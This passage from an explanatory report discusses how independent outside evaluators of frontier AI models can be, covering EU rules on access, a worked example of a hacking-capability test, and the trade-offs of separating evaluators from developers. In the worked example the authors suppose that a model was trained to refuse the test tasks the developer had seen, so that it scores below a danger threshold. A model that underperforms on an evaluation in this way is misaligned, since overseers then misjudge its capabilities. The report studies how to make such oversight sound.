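Companies still choose these evaluators, and the EU has been slower to settle what "independent" means. In June 2026 the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on that question in its *Call for participants* (2026). It has since presented a report on it in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

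The Commission can also evaluate models itself under the AI Act. Draft rules from early 2026 would let it see a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the systems that host the model, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. The Commission could get every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. This would make EU evaluators more like nuclear inspectors than like METR's team at Anthropic.

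### One evaluation and three changes

Suppose an unpaid evaluator tests whether a new model can break into company networks. The developer provides its test harness and free computing, has seen 200 of the 300 test tasks, and can ask for changes to the report. It treats a score above 10% as dangerous. The model solves 10 of the 200 tasks the developer has seen and 15 of the other 100. Its overall score is 8.3%, so the evaluator reports that the model is below the threshold.

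The evaluator would largely satisfy a rule about fees and shares, because it takes no money and none of its staff own shares in the developer. The free computing is worth something, though, and the developer can withdraw it. Adan and colleagues treat such credits as giving an evaluator only partial control of its resources, while they count a charitable grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts. The bigger problems are in the other rows of the table: the developer supplied the software, knows most of the tasks and can influence the report.

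The first change would be to report results on the unseen tasks separately and base the verdict on them. The model solved 15% of these tasks, well above the threshold. The developer may have trained the model to refuse the tasks that the developer knew about. The evaluator should choose at random which tasks to withhold, to rule out that the unseen ones were just easier. It should also withhold more tasks. With 15 successes in 100 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 23%. With 30 in 200, the range narrows to between 11% and 21%, all above the threshold.

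If an expert takes two days to write and check each task, 200 tasks take 400 working days, or nearly two years for one person. The evaluator can reduce the work per model by using the same tasks on several developers' models. It needs each developer to agree in writing not to keep or study the tasks.

Next, the evaluator would check the borrowed harness and run a sample of the tasks with its own harness. The model can stay on the developer's servers, but the evaluator should run its harness and store the logs on machines it controls. This takes several weeks of engineering, and the developer has to explain the model's settings so that the evaluator's harness doesn't handicap the model. If the developer's harness stops each attempt too early, the evaluator's can show what the model does with more time.

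The last change is a contract, signed before the first test, that guarantees enough computing for the whole evaluation and one full repeat. It would let the developer redact only named kinds of information, such as trade secrets and instructions for an attack, and would not let it change the conclusion. It would also let the evaluator report what the developer had refused to provide. Such a contract takes little effort to write, but it requires the developer to give up power, and the evaluator can't make the developer agree unless a law requires it.

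These changes would remove most of the dependence in this evaluation, and an outside donor could pay for the first two. The evaluator would still need the developer's permission to test the next model.

### What separation costs

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which presents AI companies' view of outside evaluation, says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because a company's own teams know its systems best. It adds that outside tests take time and computing, put trade secrets at risk and require qualified people, who are in short supply. These problems are real, though the forum's members have a reason to stress them, since many would fall on those companies.

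Separate software can make an evaluation worse. In the earlier example, two checks each miss a dangerous ability 10% of the time and, with a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 5.5% of the time. If a fully separate team replaces the second check but is less skilled at drawing out the model's abilities, and misses this one 30% of the time, both checks miss it only 3% of the time. The replacement makes the evaluation worse once the separate team misses the ability more than 55% of the time. ARC Prize's standard harness suggests that this can happen, since it badly understated what Astra could do with OpenAI's adapter.

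Strict rules on personal ties would shrink an already small pool of qualified evaluators, which Kalkar and colleagues say overlaps heavily with AI companies' staff. Suppose 40 people can design a certain kind of test, and 25 of them have worked for a leading developer in the past four years. Banning those 25 would leave 15. Requiring disclosure instead would exclude nobody, and barring people only from evaluating their former employers would leave most of them available for any one evaluation. But the 15 outsiders might notice things the others overlook, because evaluators and AI company staff often share friends and ideas about AI risk, as Kalkar and colleagues report.

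Every extra organisation with deep access makes a leak more likely. If each has a 1% chance of leaking secrets in a year, the chance that at least one of five will leak is about 5%. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising visitors, limiting what they can take away, vetting them and making them wait before joining a rival developer. Developers also worry that visitors will find evidence of wrongdoing that could end up in court. That risk is bad for the company, but it doesn't justify keeping evaluators out, because the public benefits when such evidence comes to light.

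The forum wants evaluators to receive "only the minimum information necessary". Charnock and colleagues would instead let embedded evaluators have whatever they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. The forum's rule protects secrets better, but someone has to decide what is necessary before anyone knows the results. If the developer decides, it may leave out a record that would have changed the evaluators' conclusion.

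Delay is harder to avoid. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, as Kalkar and colleagues note, and an evaluation of 20 business days takes nearly half that time. If a pooled fund also needed eight weeks to invite and judge bids, the next model could be out before the work began. The fund could avoid this by assigning evaluators to each developer a year or two in advance. Delay also makes users wait longer for a model that may turn out to be safe, though it benefits them if the evaluation finds a danger before release.

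Results from separate tests are harder to compare. If one evaluator finds that a model solves 15% of one set of hacking tasks and another finds that a rival model solves 8% of a different set, readers can't tell which model is more dangerous. The forum notes that the lack of technical standards already causes this problem. Evaluators can reduce it by adding a common set of tasks to their own tests, as long as they don't base the verdict on that set alone.

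### What to separate and what to share

Only some parts of an evaluation need to be separate, and the forum's distinction between confirming a result and testing its robustness helps show which ones. To confirm that a developer ran its test correctly, an outside team should start with the same questions and software, because it is looking for mistakes in how the developer used them. To test whether the conclusion holds up, the team needs its own methods.

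The forum also describes "supplementation", in which outside experts help a developer design its tests. A biologist might write questions about dangerous viruses that no one at the company could write. This can greatly improve the company's own evaluation, but the biologist should not then be the independent check on it. The ban on auditors keeping their clients' books follows the same principle.

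According to the forum, confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, while those near or above one might need robustness tests as well. This reserves scarce experts for the riskiest models. But a developer usually judges the distance to the threshold with its own tests. If its harness fails to reveal a hacking ability, the model will seem far from danger and get only a confirmation, which may repeat the error. Even models that seem safe therefore need a small sample of separate tests.

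Receiving information from the developer compromises an evaluator's independence less than letting the developer control the test. An evaluator can accept technical documents, training records, advice on settings and a copy of the developer's harness and still reach its own verdict, if it checks them and tests some of the results another way. It should be more careful about what it gives back. If it finds a serious security hole during testing, it should tell the developer at once so the developer can fix it, but it can withhold the hidden questions that exposed the hole and use them to check the repair.
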